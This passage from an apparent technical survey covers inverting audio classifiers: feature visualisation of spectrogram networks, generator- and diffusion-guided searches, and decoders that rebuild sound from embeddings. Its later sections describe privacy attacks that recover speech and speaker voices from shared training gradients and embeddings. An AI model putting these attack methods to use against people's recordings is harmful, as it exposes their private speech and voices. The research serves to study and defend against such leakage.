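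For inversion, this makes adversarial structure inaudible without removing it, because the search can still make any change below the threshold. A more useful rule would delete everything below the threshold after each step, so that the score had to come from audible parts of the clip. That would remove hidden patterns but leave audible ones that people can't make sense of.

The starting point acts as a prior, as it does in a waveform search. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) shows examples from FLINT, a method for explaining a network's decisions, on noisy recordings of a rooster and a sheep. Each search started from a weakened copy of the recording's log-mel spectrogram. Its 1,500 steps mostly added specific patterns to that copy, and only these additions are evidence about the network.

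### Listening to a music network

Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, got natural-sounding material from a spectrogram network by starting with a real excerpt instead of searching from noise. Their network has five convolutional layers and sorts four-second clips into ballad, dance and hip-hop with 75% accuracy. They fed it the excerpt, took one filter's response and ran it backwards through the layers to get a spectrogram of what the filter had picked out. They then added the original excerpt's phases and converted the result to sound, a process they call auralisation.

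Many first-layer filters detected note onsets. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting the weights, which in the first layer apply directly to the spectrogram. Second-layer filters picked out bass notes or sustained harmonies. In the third layer, one filter followed the top notes of the music and another extracted the kick drum with very good audio quality. Fourth-layer filters were harder to name, and Choi and colleagues could describe the fifth-layer results only as textures.

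The recording already contained the kick drum and its phases, so a filter that merely suppressed everything else would make the drum sound just as good. The good sound is therefore not evidence that the filter stores a detailed model of a drum. Auralisation shows which parts of a sound a filter responds to, but can't produce a sound that the excerpt doesn't contain. The filters' names are also interpretations based on only four excerpts. One fifth-layer filter did not respond at all to the only hip-hop track, which Choi and colleagues took as a sign that it might help to identify hip-hop, but one track is very little evidence.

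In a further experiment that relied less on interpretation, Choi and colleagues made 224 simple signals by combining instruments, chords and keys, and compared the patterns that each filter picked out. Changing the key had the least effect across the network as a whole, which makes sense for a network that classifies genre. Changing the instrument had the most effect in the first layer and much less in the fifth.

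### Vowels in a speech recogniser

Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, studied a network that predicts letters from mel spectrograms. Starting from noise, they optimised inputs of 206 time steps by 128 bands for single neurons, with weak L1 and L2 penalties. The results for the first two layers looked like features of a spectrogram, such as energy moving towards higher frequencies. The results for the eighth layer and for the letter "a" at the output did not look like spectrograms at all.

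They concluded that the network had not learned a single abstract pattern for each letter. This is plausible because English "a" has several pronunciations, but the failed search is weak evidence for it, since adversarial structure could make the result unreadable even if the network had learned such a pattern. The result for "a" also contained zeros at the beginning and end, which they took as a sign that the network doesn't use its full input. An L1 penalty would produce the same zeros wherever the input matters only slightly, so repeating the search with a weaker penalty would be a useful check.

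Krug and Stober later chose a narrower target. In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020), they found the five second-layer neurons that responded most strongly to /AE/, the vowel in "cat", and optimised one input for all five. They started from almost uniform values and ran only 16 steps. The result had high energy around 700 and 1,900 Hz. These are the vowel's formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish it from other vowels.

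This is good evidence of what those neurons respond to. Size penalties contain no information about vowels, so the two peaks must have come from the network. An average of real /AE/ recordings also showed peaks at the same frequencies. For neurons responding to /T/, the optimal input contained several rapid drops in energy across most frequencies, much like a repeated "t" burst. The repetition is probably an artefact, because nothing in the search fixed when the burst should occur.

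Krug and Stober left out the results for deeper layers, whose repetitive patterns differed from one another but looked too unnatural to interpret. The successful vowel pattern came from an early layer, so it is not typical. Krug and Stober warn that stronger constraints, which might have made the deeper results look better, could also mislead. Both papers present their results as pictures, so it is unknown whether the /AE/ pattern would sound like a vowel. The 2018 paper leaves turning such patterns into sound to future work.

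Soomro and colleagues likewise got unnatural speech features when they optimised the input of their command classifier directly, and more natural ones when they used a learned decoder. Optimising a spectrogram instead of a waveform avoids phase noise but can't remove adversarial structure. In a linear detector, a change that follows the weights has a larger effect than a random change of the same size, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 36,225 samples to 9,200 mel values therefore only reduces that factor from about 190 to 96.

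## Can a generative model keep the search among natural sounds?

Hand-written penalties describe natural sound only crudely. A smoothness penalty, for example, doesn't distinguish a vowel from a smooth smear of energy. A generative model learns from many recordings which sounds are likely, and produces new ones, often from a short list of numbers called a code. The researcher can then adjust the code, which the generator turns into sound, so the classifier only scores sounds that the generator can make.

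Researchers also train decoders to rebuild a recording from its embedding, as in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026). This measures what the embedding kept. The searches below instead look for any sound that a class or unit responds to, with no original recording to rebuild.

### Searching over codes

If G is the generator and z the code, G(z) is a sound or a spectrogram, and the search maximises

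h(G(z)) + λ log p(z)

where h is the activation or class score of interest and p(z) is the probability of the code under the distribution used to train the generator. Both networks stay fixed. The software computes the gradient of h with respect to the sound x, as in a direct search, and then carries it back through the generator:

∂h/∂z = Jᵀ ∂h/∂x

Here J is a table of how much each value in the sound changes with each number in the code. A step of size α along this gradient changes the sound by roughly αJJᵀ ∂h/∂x, so the step loses any part of the classifier's gradient that a small change in the code can't produce. If that gradient is mostly fine speckle and the generator only makes smooth, speech-like patterns, the step adds very little of the speckle to the sound.

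The weight λ controls how far the search can move from typical codes to get a higher score. Training codes are usually drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, for which log p(z) is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so the second term penalises the size of the code. A typical code of 128 numbers has a squared size of about 128. The generator learned to make natural sounds from codes like that, and its training barely constrains its output for a code ten times larger. A small λ lets the search reach such codes, while a very large λ pulls every code towards zero, so the result sounds much the same whichever class the researcher chose.

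Ideally the penalty would use the probability of the sound itself, but this is usually unavailable. Mishra and colleagues argue that log p(z) is a reasonable substitute if the generator is well trained. The substitution also requires that a small change in the code changes the sound by roughly the same amount throughout the code space. Where the sound changes much more, the probability is spread over a wider range of sounds, so a probable code can still give a rare sound.

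Small changes add up less when there are fewer numbers to adjust. In a linear detector, a change that follows the weights affects the score 96 times as much as a random change of the same size when the input is the singing detector's mel spectrogram. For a code of 128 numbers, the factor falls to about 11, provided all the numbers in the code affect the score about equally.

A direct search also leaves its starting noise in the directions the classifier ignores. In a generator's smaller code space, those directions might control the pitch of the voice or the sound of the room, so the generator produces natural detail instead of noise. This makes the results sound better but harder to interpret, because a listener can't hear which parts the classifier needed.

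### Spoken commands through a decoder

Soomro and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognised the 35 spoken commands with 82.75% accuracy. Their generator was the decoder of an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a spectrogram into a code and the decoder rebuilds the spectrogram from it. They trained the autoencoder on the command recordings and then searched over the decoder's codes. They describe no penalty on unlikely codes, so only the decoder kept the results close to speech.

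For each word they ran 10,000 searches from random spectrogram values and 10,000 from random codes. They then tested the results on a second classifier, which had the same design and training but had not been used in the search. They turned a selection of the successful results into sound with a WaveNet vocoder, and online workers rated how clear each clip was, from 1 (completely unclear speech) to 5.

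| Measure | Direct search | Search through the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Target classifier gives the intended word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Twin classifier gives the intended word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words with an average rating above 1.5, starting from noise | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average rating, starting from real speech | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The twin's classifications are the most informative result. Random guessing would produce the intended word 2.9% of the time, so most of what the direct search added to the spectrograms worked only on the network that guided it. Crawford and colleagues' work on images suggested that large changes mostly use features of the data, which other networks should share. But for this classifier, at least, the direct search seems to have mainly found quirks of one network.

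The results transferred nine times as often with the decoder. The 67.5% is not far below the target classifier's accuracy on real recordings, and the twin's accuracy was presumably similar. But transfer doesn't prove that the clip shows what the target classifier learned. The decoder may have supplied parts of the word that the target classifier doesn't need, and the twin would respond to those too.

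Soomro and colleagues also found that searching through the decoder reached higher activations than searching directly, even though the decoder can produce only a fraction of all possible spectrograms. The direct search could in principle have reached any of the decoder's outputs, so it must have got stuck or stopped early. This is good evidence that a smaller space makes the search easier.

The listeners' ratings are less impressive than 23 words out of 35 suggests. A rating of 2 meant poor but audible speech, so an average of 1.5 could mean that half the listeners heard no speech. They also saw the intended word before rating the clip, which probably helped them hear it, and nobody tested whether they could identify the word without seeing it first. Some averages are based on only about 15 ratings. The direct search got the better ratings for the long words "backward" and "forward".

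The direct method did better overall when the search started from a real recording. Much of the recording survives a direct search, so its rating of 3.58 largely reflects the quality of the original speech. The vocoder alone limits ratings to about 4.0. The other method passes the recording through the encoder and decoder before the search begins, which smooths away detail. The drop to 2.97 is roughly the quality lost by using this particular autoencoder.

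Soomro and colleagues then used the decoder to study the classifier's mistakes. They encoded misclassified recordings, moved each code towards the correct word, and plotted the codes before and after. Codes for the same word moved in the same direction whoever was speaking, from which the team concluded that differences between speakers caused many of the errors. This conclusion is tentative because the plots used t-SNE, which shows many-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances and directions. Measuring the error rate for each speaker would test the conclusion directly.

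### A GAN for the singing detector

Mishra and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, for their singing detector. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator learns to make examples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They trained theirs on pop songs from a public music collection, so that the generator turns 128 random numbers into a mel spectrogram like those the detector takes as input. The detector plays no part in this training, so the same generator can be used for any unit in the detector, or for another classifier with the same kind of input.

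The search optimised the pre-sigmoid score, which has no upper limit, so the settings mattered a great deal. Mishra and colleagues tried three values each for λ, the step size and the number of steps, and ran 50 searches with each of the 27 combinations.

To choose between them without listening to all 1,350 results, they compared the detector's responses to the generated examples with its responses to the 50 real training excerpts that scored highest. If μ stands for the average response and σ for its standard deviation, the distance is

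D = (μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)²

A low distance means that the generated examples score about as high as the strongest real singing and vary about as much. The first term penalises examples that score far higher than anything real, as adversarial examples often do. The second penalises a set in which every search has ended in the same place.

The best setting had a distance of 1.7, the median 36 and the worst 1,558. Even the median setting produced spectrograms with slightly too much high-frequency energy. The worst setting raised the score to 78 but produced sparse, unrealistic spectrograms, so a generator does not guarantee natural results.

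The best and worst settings had the same λ of 0.001. For a typical code, that makes the penalty about 0.06, which is negligible when responses rise by around six points. The best setting's search took 100 steps that each moved every number in the code by at most about 0.01, so no number could move by much more than 1, its standard deviation in training. The worst setting's search took 1,000 steps of up to 0.1 each, enough to move a number by 100. So the best setting's results stayed natural mostly because the search was short, and each result stayed close to the random code it started from.

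Starting from the same code, Mishra and colleagues ran one search to maximise the detector's probability of singing and another to minimise it. In four examples, the first search raised the probability to between 95% and 99.8%, and the second lowered it to below 0.2%. The high-scoring examples had more harmonics, fewer drum hits and little energy below the vocal range, while the low-scoring ones had stronger drums and more bass.

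Pairing the searches is a good design because both results share a generator and a starting point, so the difference between them must come from the detector's gradient. But the generator affects how that difference sounds. If prominent vocals usually come with quiet drums in the pop songs it was trained on, a search for more voice may also remove the drums, whether or not the detector responds to drums.

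Nobody carried out a formal listening study. Mishra and colleagues mention that initial listening agreed with what they saw in the spectrograms, and leave larger tests to future work. They propose, for example, showing people the generated examples and asking them to predict what the detector will do with new recordings. Unlike ratings of sound quality, this would measure whether people learn anything about the detector from the examples.

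Their distance is also limited because it compares one number per clip. A clip made of adversarial structure therefore passes if its response happens to be as high as that of real singing. The distance can reject settings that overshoot, but it is weak evidence of whether the remaining examples sound like music.

### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent work on generating sound uses diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it a little at a time. To train one, the software mixes each recording x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions,

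x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. This is equivalent to learning ∇ log p(x_t), the direction in which x_t becomes more probable as a noisy recording.

A classifier can steer this process. By Bayes' rule, the direction towards sounds of class y is

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

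The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier's gradient supplies the second. In practice, people multiply the second by a guidance strength γ:

∇ log p(x_t) + γ ∇ log p(y | x_t)

This makes the process favour sounds roughly in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x)^γ. Suppose one clip is 100 times as likely as another to occur naturally, but the classifier gives the likelier clip a probability of 0.5 for "yes" and the other 0.9. At γ = 1, the process strongly favours the likelier clip. At γ = 8, the ratio between the classifier's probabilities grows from 1.8 to 1.8⁸, or about 110, so the process slightly favours the less natural clip. Raising γ therefore has much the same effect as lowering λ in a search over codes.

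The two methods can also be combined. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature visualisation method for images. Gradient ascent adjusts the compressed representation inside a diffusion model, starting from an image that already shows the feature.

### Classifiers and half-denoised sound

Guidance needs the classifier's gradient at every noise level, but an ordinary classifier is not trained on partly denoised sound. Early in the process the input is nearly all noise, so the classifier's outputs and gradients are unreliable. Most work on this problem concerns counterfactual explanations, which are small, realistic changes to an image that change a classifier's output.

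The standard remedy is to train the classifier on noisy inputs. This works well for generating sounds but poorly for explaining an existing classifier, because the gradient then comes from a different network, as it does after adversarial training.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduces DiME, which keeps the original classifier. At each step it removes the noise completely, applies the classifier to the clean image, and uses the gradient to steer the noisy one. This is slow, taking about 1,800 diffusion steps per image according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026). A faster option is to use the diffusion model's estimate of the clean sound after a single step. But at high noise levels that estimate is close to an average of many possible sounds, and a classifier is unlikely to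 have seen such averages in training either.

Even on clean inputs, the gradient may point towards adversarial structure. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) regularises the classifier's gradient with a helper model, which is adversarially trained, and this makes the changes more meaningful to people. Some of that meaning could come from the helper model instead of the classifier under examination. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the helper model by pruning the classifier's gradient and changing only the region that a visual explanation marks as important.

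### Guided diffusion in audio

Three audio projects from 2026 use another network's gradient to steer a diffusion model, all with the aim of creating or repairing sound. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses this method to explain an existing audio classifier.

The closest work to a class inversion is Makarov and Gerkmann's *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026). They used a classifier trained on noisy inputs to guide the generation of mel spectrograms of the spoken digits "zero" to "nine", then converted the spectrograms to sound with a vocoder. They measured the results with the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's embeddings for generated and real clips. Mishra and colleagues' distance applies the same calculation to a single number.

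This distance, computed with embeddings from a separate digit classifier, fell from 0.17 to 0.03 at a guidance strength of 3. The guidance therefore moved the clips towards features that another classifier also responds to, which is encouraging because direct searches transferred poorly. But a similar distance computed with a general audio network rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.82, so the clips became more typical as digits but not as recordings. An automatic estimate of speech quality improved a little, from 3.06 to 3.25 out of 5. The paper reports no ratings by listeners.

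Makarov and Gerkmann mainly wanted to know whether the classifier could replace most of the diffusion model. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained a small network to estimate the denoising direction from its internal activations. The combination did about as well as a full diffusion model, so the classifier's layers must keep a lot of detail about the spectrogram, including some that it doesn't need to name the digit.

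They also gave the small network some gradients based on a rough measure of how likely an input is,

log Σ_c exp(s_c)

which comes from the classifier's own scores s_c. Without these gradients, the Fréchet distance for unguided clips rose from 0.17 to 0.28. It is tempting to use this measure as a prior that needs no outside generator. However, adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training has little reason to make the total lower for static than for speech. Makarov and Gerkmann note that training a classifier to make this measure accurate is often unstable, and use it only as a source of clues for the small network.

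In *Low-Resource Guidance for Controllable Latent Audio Diffusion*, Novack, Zukowski and colleagues (2026) steered a music generator with a beat tracker and a pitch detector. The generator works on a compressed version of the sound, so the gradient must pass back through its decoder at each guided step. With the beat tracker, this raised the time per clip from 11 to 150 seconds and memory use from about 5.5 to 30 gigabytes.

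To save that time, they trained small networks to predict the beat tracker's output directly from the compressed sound. A clip then took under 18 seconds. The small networks worked better when trained on the generator's own half-finished sounds than on real music with added noise. Listeners rated how well the music followed the requested beats at 4.0 out of 5 with the half-finished sounds and 2.9 with the noisy music, so even a network trained on noisy inputs does worse if the noise is the wrong kind. The shortcut is less suited to explanation because its gradient comes from a stand-in for the beat tracker.

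Novack and colleagues applied guidance only during the first 20% of the steps, because guiding more strongly or for longer can push the result away from natural music. When they computed the gradient through the full decoder, the music followed the controls but its quality fell, and they had to blur the guidance with noise. A diffusion model corrects the sound after each guidance step, but evidently it can't always make it natural again.

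Aspis and Gannot (2026) used guidance to restore poor drum recordings in *MiDiff*. They trained a drum-transcription network on noisy inputs to detect which drums were hit and when, then used its gradient to steer the restoration towards the known drum pattern. Of the ten guidance strengths they tried, the best reduced the Fréchet distance by only 1%, from 0.690 to 0.683. A strength of 7 raised it to 1.076. Supplying the same pattern directly to the diffusion model during training and restoration gave a distance of 0.467.

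Part of the explanation is that the unguided model already placed the drum hits so accurately that the gradient had little to correct. Aspis and Gannot add that the gradient encourages detectable hits at the right moments but carries no direct information about how a drum should sound. A guided clip could therefore contain a beautiful snare drum to which the transcription network contributed little beyond the timing, which limits what a listener can learn from it.

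### What a generator cannot make

A generator limits what an inversion can reveal. For the classifier that recognises "stop" by the gaps an audio compressor left in its training clips, a search using a generator trained on clean speech would return an ordinary "stop" and hide the fault, because the generator can't produce those gaps. A generator trained on the classifier's own recordings might reproduce them, but Soomro and colleagues' decoder, which learned from the same recordings as the classifier, smoothed away fine detail. Mishra and colleagues' generator learned from a different music collection than the detector, so it may be unable to show any peculiarity of the detector's 61 training songs.

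Some classes may be impossible to reach. In Soomro and colleagues' experiment, searches for "up", "tree" and "go" mostly produced sounds that the twin classifier labelled as other words. Perhaps the decoder can't produce these words clearly, or perhaps the target classifier has learned something odd about them. Passing real recordings of "tree" through the encoder and decoder, with no search, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the classifiers no longer recognise the word, the decoder is the cause. Listening to the same clips would also show which artefacts the decoder adds to every sound.

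A generator can sometimes reach a class missing from its training data. Makarov and Gerkmann trained diffusion models on only the digits 3, 5 and 7, or only on 4, and guided them with a classifier that covered all ten digits. Stronger guidance reduced the Fréchet distance between the generated sounds and the full set of real digits. But with strong guidance, the classifier also starts to outweigh the prior. Since the distance depends on another network's embeddings, only a listening test could show whether people hear the missing digits.

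A more basic problem is that misleading inputs also exist among the sounds a generator can make. Bhattacharya and colleagues altered clips in an audio codec's latent space, where sounds are represented in compressed form. Clips altered this way misled other systems besides the classifier of city sounds. A spoken-command classifier gave them the intended wrong label 78% of the time, and a speaker-verification system accepted nearly all of them as the chosen person. A codec has to reproduce almost any recording, including its faintest details, so it rules out far fewer sounds than a generator of spoken words does.

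Speech synthesisers are more restrictive, but Hwang and colleagues point out that a synthesiser's latent space reflects the distribution of its training speech, not the differences a recogniser uses to tell people apart. Synthetic speech can still pass as an enrolled speaker, so a fluent voice that the recogniser accepts needn't resemble that person. Finding out how much of the voice came from the recogniser requires experiments that vary the generator and the classifier separately.

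## How much of an original recording can be recovered?

Class inversion returns something typical of a class, which Pizzi and colleagues describe as an average. Recovering one particular recording, for example the one of the woman saying "yes" in a kitchen, requires numbers that a network computed from it, such as a layer's activations, an embedding, or the gradient that the recording produced during training.

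Engineers often store or send these numbers instead of the audio, partly because they look harmless. The amount of the recording that can be recovered from them ranges from almost everything to little more than which instruments were playing.

### Training a decoder

A search starts afresh for every recording and may take thousands of steps. The alternative is to train a second network, called a decoder, to undo the first. The researcher runs many recordings through the frozen classifier, keeps each recording x together with its activations F(x), and trains the decoder D to minimise the average of

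‖D(F(x)) − x‖²

Once a decoder has been trained, it can invert a new set of activations in a single pass. Training requires only pairs of sounds and activations, so it can be done without access to the classifier's weights.

A search and a decoder can give very different results for the same layer. Suppose a late layer responds identically to a spoken "yes" and to a certain burst of static. The search may well return the static, but a decoder trained on speech will return speech, because its training data contained no static paired with those activations. A decoder is therefore the better tool for finding out what a layer preserves of a recording, though it is poor at revealing strange sounds that produce the same activations.

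Training on squared error makes the output blurry. Many recordings can produce the same activations e, and the output with the lowest average error is the mean of them all:

D(e) = E[x | F(x) = e]

If a layer encodes the presence of a flute but not its pitch, and the training data contains equally many flutes at 400 and 500 Hz, the best decoder outputs their average, with both notes at half strength, although no recording contained both. Averaging is more damaging when the decoder outputs waveforms, because a clip and its sign-flipped copy have the same magnitude spectrogram. If both are equally common, the mean waveform for that spectrogram is silence. This is one reason to have the decoder output a spectrogram and to estimate the phase in a later step.

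A generative decoder avoids the blur by generating one likely recording instead of the mean. It would produce a single clear flute note, but at the wrong pitch half the time.

### What each layer keeps

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, trained eight decoders, one for each layer of the singing detector described earlier. Each decoder was trained on about 100,000 excerpts to reconstruct a given excerpt, unlike the GAN that Mishra and colleagues later used on this detector. To reduce blur, the training loss also compared the detector's activations for the original and the reconstruction. This did not lower the spectrogram error, but it should make the reconstructions perceptually closer to the original.

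Reconstructions from the first two layers were nearly perfect copies of the spectrogram. Those from the deepest convolutional layer still kept the harmonics and the rough timing of the notes, which is not surprising, since that layer outputs 44,352 numbers for an input of 9,200. Pooling then reduces these to 4,928, and the next two layers reduce them to 256 and 64. The 256 numbers still preserved some harmonics and approximate note onsets. With 64, both were lost, and the decoder produced energy at high frequencies for excerpts with singing and at low frequencies for those without.

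Mishra and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the layer mostly holds the detector's decision. That seems right, but the high and low frequencies may not show what the detector relies on. If a layer kept only the decision, the best decoder would return either the average excerpt with singing or the average one without, whatever evidence the decision was based on.

A speech recogniser discards different information. In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) rebuilt speech from the layer activations of recognisers trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. One design has four convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers, which pass information along the recording in both directions. The decoder that rebuilt the speech received the activations for only one moment at a time, so that it couldn't use context to fill gaps.

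They then gave the rebuilt speech to a speaker-verification system. Its equal error rate was 3.3% on real recordings (guessing would give 50%). On speech rebuilt from the version trained with added noise, the rate was 4.4% for the first convolutional layer and 7.2% for the last, then rose to 16.5%, 30.0% and 48.1% for the first, third and fifth recurrent layers. People matching voices by ear also did well up to the convolutional layers and much worse after the first recurrent layer.

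Background noise faded too, provided the recogniser had been trained on noisy speech. In one example, piano music disappeared at the first recurrent layer of the noise-trained version but remained in the spectrogram from the ordinary version.

These results probably overstate how much of the speaker's voice is lost. Deeper layers also gave less intelligible speech, and a listener or a verification system may fail to recognise a voice because the reconstruction is poor. Training a classifier to identify the speaker directly from the activations would distinguish poor reconstruction from lost information about the speaker. The speech recognisers were also weak by current standards, getting 22% to 31% of words wrong.

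Convolutional networks trained for other tasks can also preserve spoken words. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* cites Comanducci and colleagues (2021), who reconstructed speech from the intermediate features of such networks. The words remained recognisable as long as the features came from before the fully connected layers, which merge all positions in the input.

### One decoder, four encoders

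Comparing networks is hard when studies use different decoders. In October 2026, Marios Glytsos and Brian McFee used the same generative decoder for four pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn sound into embeddings. VGGish and ConvNeXt were trained to classify sounds, and CLAP was trained to match sounds with written descriptions. EnCodec, an audio codec trained to reproduce its input, served as a control.

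The decoder began as Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model that generates sound from text. Glytsos and McFee replaced the text input with an embedding passed through one learned linear layer. They trained a separate copy for each encoder on 219,810 music tracks. They removed the vocals from all the music because the original model had been trained mainly on instrumental recordings and sound effects.

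They tested the copies on five-second clips from 26,367 other tracks, by artists absent from the training data. For each reconstruction, they ranked all the original clips by similarity to it and recorded the rank of the correct one. Random guessing would rank it first about 0.004% of the time. They also ran a music tagger on each reconstruction and its original, and counted how many of the ten most likely tags, such as genres and instruments, the two shared.

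| Encoder | Numbers per clip | Right clip ranked first | Right clip in top ten | Shared tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 73% |
| CLAP, one vector per clip | 512 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 75% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2,560 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | about 13,000 | 9.4% | 20.1% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | about 89,000 | 35.2% | 53.9% | 81% |
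| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 85% |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The share of clips ranked first rises more than 200-fold from VGGish to EnCodec, while the proportion of shared tags rises only from 73% to 85%. A reconstruction from VGGish or CLAP can have the right instruments and texture but the wrong notes at the wrong moments. Reconstructions from VGGish kept the coarse rhythm and overall balance of frequencies but followed the harmonies less faithfully. In reconstructions from a single CLAP vector, the bass still came and went roughly as it did in the original.

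The tag figures are harder to interpret than the rankings because Glytsos and McFee don't report how many tags unrelated clips share. Two random pop songs with the vocals removed might share half their tags.

Even the weakest result is far above chance. VGGish ranked the right clip first for about 100 tracks, when only one would be expected by guessing. Someone who shares VGGish embeddings to avoid sharing copyrighted music still reveals some of that music, though very little of most clips.

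The size of the embedding explains only part of the ranking. Without averaging, ConvNeXt's embedding has nearly as many numbers as EnCodec's, but it put the right clip first less than half as often. EnCodec's embedding has to keep the details needed to reproduce the sound, while a classifier's can lose any that don't help to identify it. EnCodec also divides the clip into 750 time steps, compared with ConvNeXt's 16 or 17, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

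Comparisons within one encoder are cleaner. Averaging ConvNeXt's output over its seven frequency positions leaves the network unchanged but cuts the share of clips ranked first from 35.2% to 9.4%. The information was present in the network's output, and averaging discarded it or made it unusable.

### When the decoder is at fault

The decoder receives only the embedding and random noise, so it can't find the right clip more often than chance unless the embedding contains information about that clip. Success is therefore good evidence that the encoder preserves such information, but failure may mean either that the information is missing or that this decoder couldn't use it.

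A decoder can miss information that the encoder kept, as the results for EnCodec show. EnCodec's own decoder led to the right clip every time, while the shared decoder, given almost the same encoder output, did so 89.4% of the time. VGGish and CLAP have no purpose-built decoders for comparison, so their figures are lower limits on what can be recovered. The shared decoder was adapted from a model that took text as input. Each encoder's output was fed to it through a single linear layer, and training took about 36 hours per encoder. Glytsos and McFee note that an attack tailored to one encoder might recover more, but would make the encoders harder to compare.

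A mismatch between training and test data causes the same problem. The decoders for the singing detector made larger errors on a second music collection at every layer except the first two. The detector and the decoders were trained on the same songs, so the larger errors could come from either network.

A decoder can also fail to recover information that is easy to get another way. For example, a classifier can try to identify the speaker directly from the embedding, without reconstructing the speech. This test matters more for privacy, and it often succeeds where reconstruction fails.

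### Recordings in shared gradients

Companies can use federated learning to train a speech model on people's phones without collecting the recordings. Each phone computes a gradient from its own recordings and sends only that gradient to a server, which uses it to update the shared model. According to *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2023), Google has trained keyword spotters this way and Apple has trained a speaker-verification model.

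*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that private images and text can be recovered almost exactly from gradients, which people had long thought were safe to share.

The reason is visible in a single unit. If the unit computes z = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the derivative of the loss L with respect to each weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂z) · xᵢ

The factor ∂L/∂z is the same for every weight in a unit, so the gradient is a scaled copy of the unit's input. Inputs of 3, 0 and 5 with a factor of 0.2 give gradients of 0.6, 0 and 1. In a network with many layers the copies are harder to interpret, but an attacker who knows the network can search for a sound that produces the same gradient, just as representation inversion searches for a sound that produces the same activations.

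Reconstruction from a gradient can usually draw on far more values than reconstruction from an embedding. The small command classifier that Li and colleagues attacked takes a spectrogram of 1,024 values and has about 1.6 million weights, so the gradient for one clip contains about 1.6 million derivatives. That may be many times more than is needed to determine the clip, whereas an embedding of 512 numbers leaves most of it undetermined.

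In one experiment, 400 one-second spoken commands were recovered, each from the gradient of that clip alone. When the classifier used mel spectrograms, the recovered spectrogram was almost exact, and the resulting sound scored 0.80 on an automatic measure of intelligibility. Sound made from the true spectrogram scored 0.81, so nearly all the remaining damage came from converting the spectrogram to sound. A speaker-verification system accepted 90.5% of the recovered clips as the original speaker.

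When the classifier used MFCCs, a further compressed form of the mel spectrogram, intelligibility fell to 0.43 and the system accepted only 2.5%. Sound made from the true MFCCs scored 0.79, so the features hold enough information for intelligible speech, and the search failed to recover it. MFCCs are therefore not a reliable defence, since a better search could succeed.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2024), in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Acoustic Signals*, report that their attack works with either kind of feature, and discuss countermeasures. However, the IEEE has excluded the paper from distribution because nobody presented it at the conference, so this is weak evidence.

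*How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2025) extends the attack from one-second clips to whole passages of speech by dividing the spectrogram into segments. The longest recovered recording lasts 139 seconds, and its mel spectrogram has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. On the one-second commands, the similarity was 0.991, compared with 0.632 for the earlier method.

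The conditions favoured the attacker. The network had only four convolutional layers, the attacker knew its design, and each gradient came from a single recording. In practice, a phone may average the gradients of many recordings before sending anything, which adds the scaled copies together.

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested batches of recordings, with weaker results. For batches of 16, a speech recogniser's transcripts of the recovered clips differed from those of the originals by 19% of words for one collection and 41% for another. Speaker similarity was also low for the second collection, at 0.23. These results may be better than a real attacker could achieve, because the printed formula guiding the batch search includes a term that compares the guess with the true spectrogram, which an attacker wouldn't have.

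They tested no defence. For images and text, Zhu and colleagues found that the most effective defence that doesn't change how the model trains was pruning, which sets many of the gradient's entries to zero. Adding random noise to the gradient also helps, but researchers working on images have removed some of that noise before reconstructing the picture. Nobody seems to have measured how well either defence protects long speech recordings.

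### A voice from a trained speech recogniser

Some speech recognisers adapt to particular speakers, so they may store information about each voice. In *GhostVec*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) tried to extract a person's voice from such a recogniser without any recording of that person. This is closer to class inversion, because it would recover a voice rather than a particular recording.

The recogniser had learned to output a label for the speaker before the words. The attack adjusts background noise until the recogniser outputs the chosen person's label, then uses its encoder's activations as a description of the voice. The attack requires the recogniser's gradients, so ordinary users of a speech service could not carry it out in this form.

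Chen and colleagues gave the vector to a speech synthesiser and used a verification system to compare the output with the real speaker. The equal error rate was 52%, no better than guessing, compared with 1.5% for speech synthesised from the person's real embedding. As with the directly optimised waveforms, the recogniser had accepted the vector, but it did not capture the speaker's voice.

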